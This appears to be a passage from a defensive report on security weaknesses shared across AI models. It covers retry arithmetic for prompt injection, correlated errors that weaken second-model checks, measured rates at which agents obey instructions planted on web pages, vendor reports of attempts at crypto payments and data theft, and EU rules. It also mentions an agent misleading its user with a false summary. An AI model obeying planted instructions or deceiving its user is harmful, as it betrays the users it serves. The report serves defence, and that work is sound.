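These ordinary mistakes on test questions make it more plausible that one attack could work on many models, but they don't measure how often that happens. The contest provides more direct evidence. Attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom worked on it. Using several suppliers therefore gives an industry some protection, mainly against attacks developed on weaker models.

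A firm may be no safer for using several models. If each model handles a different part of the work, an attacker can target the weakest. Variety helps the firm only if an attacker has to defeat every model to succeed.

### Fooling the model and finding a way out

Many attacks on agents need two things to go right. Let p be the probability that the attacker fools the model. Let q be the probability that a fooled model then has an open route to harm, such as permission to send private files to a stranger. The risk is

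risk = p × q.

Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of fooling the model, and half of all deployments have an open route. The next table shows the attacker's chance of success against a randomly chosen deployment, assuming attempts are independent and a closed route stays closed.

| Defence | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1% | 32% | 50% |
| Model ten times harder to fool on each attempt | 0.1% | 4.8% | 32% |
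| Open routes in a tenth as many deployments | 0.1% | 3.2% | 5% |

Both improvements work equally well against a single attempt. Against 500 attempts, the attacker will probably fool even the stronger model, so most of the benefit of better training disappears. Retrying raises p towards 1 but does not open a route that the software blocks. Real attempts are rarely independent, so p usually rises more slowly than in the table.

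This is a good reason to spend on permissions and other limits first, but only if those limits work the same way on every attempt. Suppose the limit is a user who approves one request in 20 without reading it. Each retry then gives the attacker another chance to get past the user as well as the model. If the user's decisions are independent of one another, reducing q (the chance of getting past the user) helps no more than reducing p (the chance of getting past the model) by the same factor.

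Some attacks don't need a separate route to harm. In a jailbreak, the model's answer may itself be the harm, so q is close to 1 unless another check stops the answer. An agent can also mislead its user with a false summary without using any tools. Making the model more resistant matters most in these cases. Limits can also make a product less useful, as CaMeL's rules did on banking tasks.

Developers sometimes add a second model to check the first, but multiplying the two error rates can make the result look safer than it is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example in which one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time. If the second model makes only mistakes that the first also makes, the figure is 5 percent.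 In general,

chance that both are wrong = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the error rates and r is the correlation between the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal values. With one type of classifier, r averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With r at 0.26, the models in the example would both be wrong about 2.2 percent of the time, more than four times as often as if their errors were independent.

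Across all the tests with that classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when the models were from the same family and 8.9 percent when they were from different families. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. A check in ordinary code, such as a list of permitted recipients, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

### What real attackers do

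The calculations don't show which attacks people attempt. Many experiments on altered images use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input affects a model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simpler methods, and that this is why security staff had not made defences against gradient-based attacks a priority.

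Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades. The researchers expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that works, but say they cannot yet prove their main claim.

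Later studies have repeated the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Smith and Ingram think ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the system. Both studies rely on work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

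Records of attacks are a poor guide to what attackers prefer. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 recorded attacks in which 53.6 percent targeted the model, 35.2 percent the data and 11.2 percent the deployment. But the records came from a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, so they would include few ordinary break-ins. Many attacks also go unreported.

A simple attack can still exploit a shared weakness. Planting an instruction on a web page requires no gradients and no access to the model, and people now do this on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had placed about 80 percent of the instructions, many of them to detect AI systems or keep them away from the sites' content. When the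 researchers added results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of cases.

The researchers also tested whether models obeyed these instructions when summarising a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the rate reached 8 percent for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the models could see the page's structure. These rates are rough estimates of p for a single, crude attempt. An attacker who revised the text could succeed more often. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed unusual wording.

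Google reported similar findings from its own search in April 2026. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or messages meant to guide or deter AI systems. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. By Google's count, malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Its search also left out most social media.

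Security vendors describe a more organised threat. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint thinks identical templates on several sites suggest organised tools, although neither it nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites trying to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. All three vendors benefit commercially from concern about these attacks. Planted instructions are also only evidence of attempted attacks and don't show that any agent obeyed them.

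For now, this evidence supports repairing known product flaws and limiting agents' permissions before defending against elaborate mathematical attacks. It is less useful for predicting future attacks. Schneider reports that the Air Force's experts thought even a government's hackers would be unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones worked, so present attacks did not predict later ones well. Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

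### Who can act

Product teams control most of q, while model makers control most of p. The other groups can make both jobs easier.

| Who | Flaws in products and shared components | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Product teams | Repair their code and update components | Limit permissions and close routes by which data can leave |
| Component maintainers | Publish fixes and choose safe default settings | Provide tools that keep track of untrusted text |
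| Model makers | Repair their own applications and record where training data came from | Train and test against new attacks, and warn other makers |
| Standards bodies | Agree on secure settings and on how to list components | Agree on tests that use adaptive attackers |
| Governments | Require prompt repairs and reports | Fund research and watch how many essential services rely on the same model |

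A product team can often finish repairing a flaw in a single system, but it must keep working on a shared weakness for as long as the product exists. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve the problem of planted instructions and move on. A budget therefore needs to cover regular retesting as well as repairs.

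Governments have a particular role because a single firm gains little by reducing the chance that many firms fail together. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to set an example in their own use of software and to regulate industries that run critical infrastructure. A government could set such an example with AI by finding out which of its essential services depend on one model and keeping a way to run them without AI. Switching to another model would be a weaker backup, because the same attack might work on both.

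The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of attack. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial examples, as well as confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

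That wording does not require a complete fix for weaknesses that have none. It also sets no maximum attack success rate. Instead, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Those benchmarks will need to include adaptive attackers to measure security realistically.

An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside Article 15, even if it had access to every message in a company. The article's requirements also apply to each system separately. If 100 providers built high-risk systems on the same model, each provider could meet them without knowing about the other 99.
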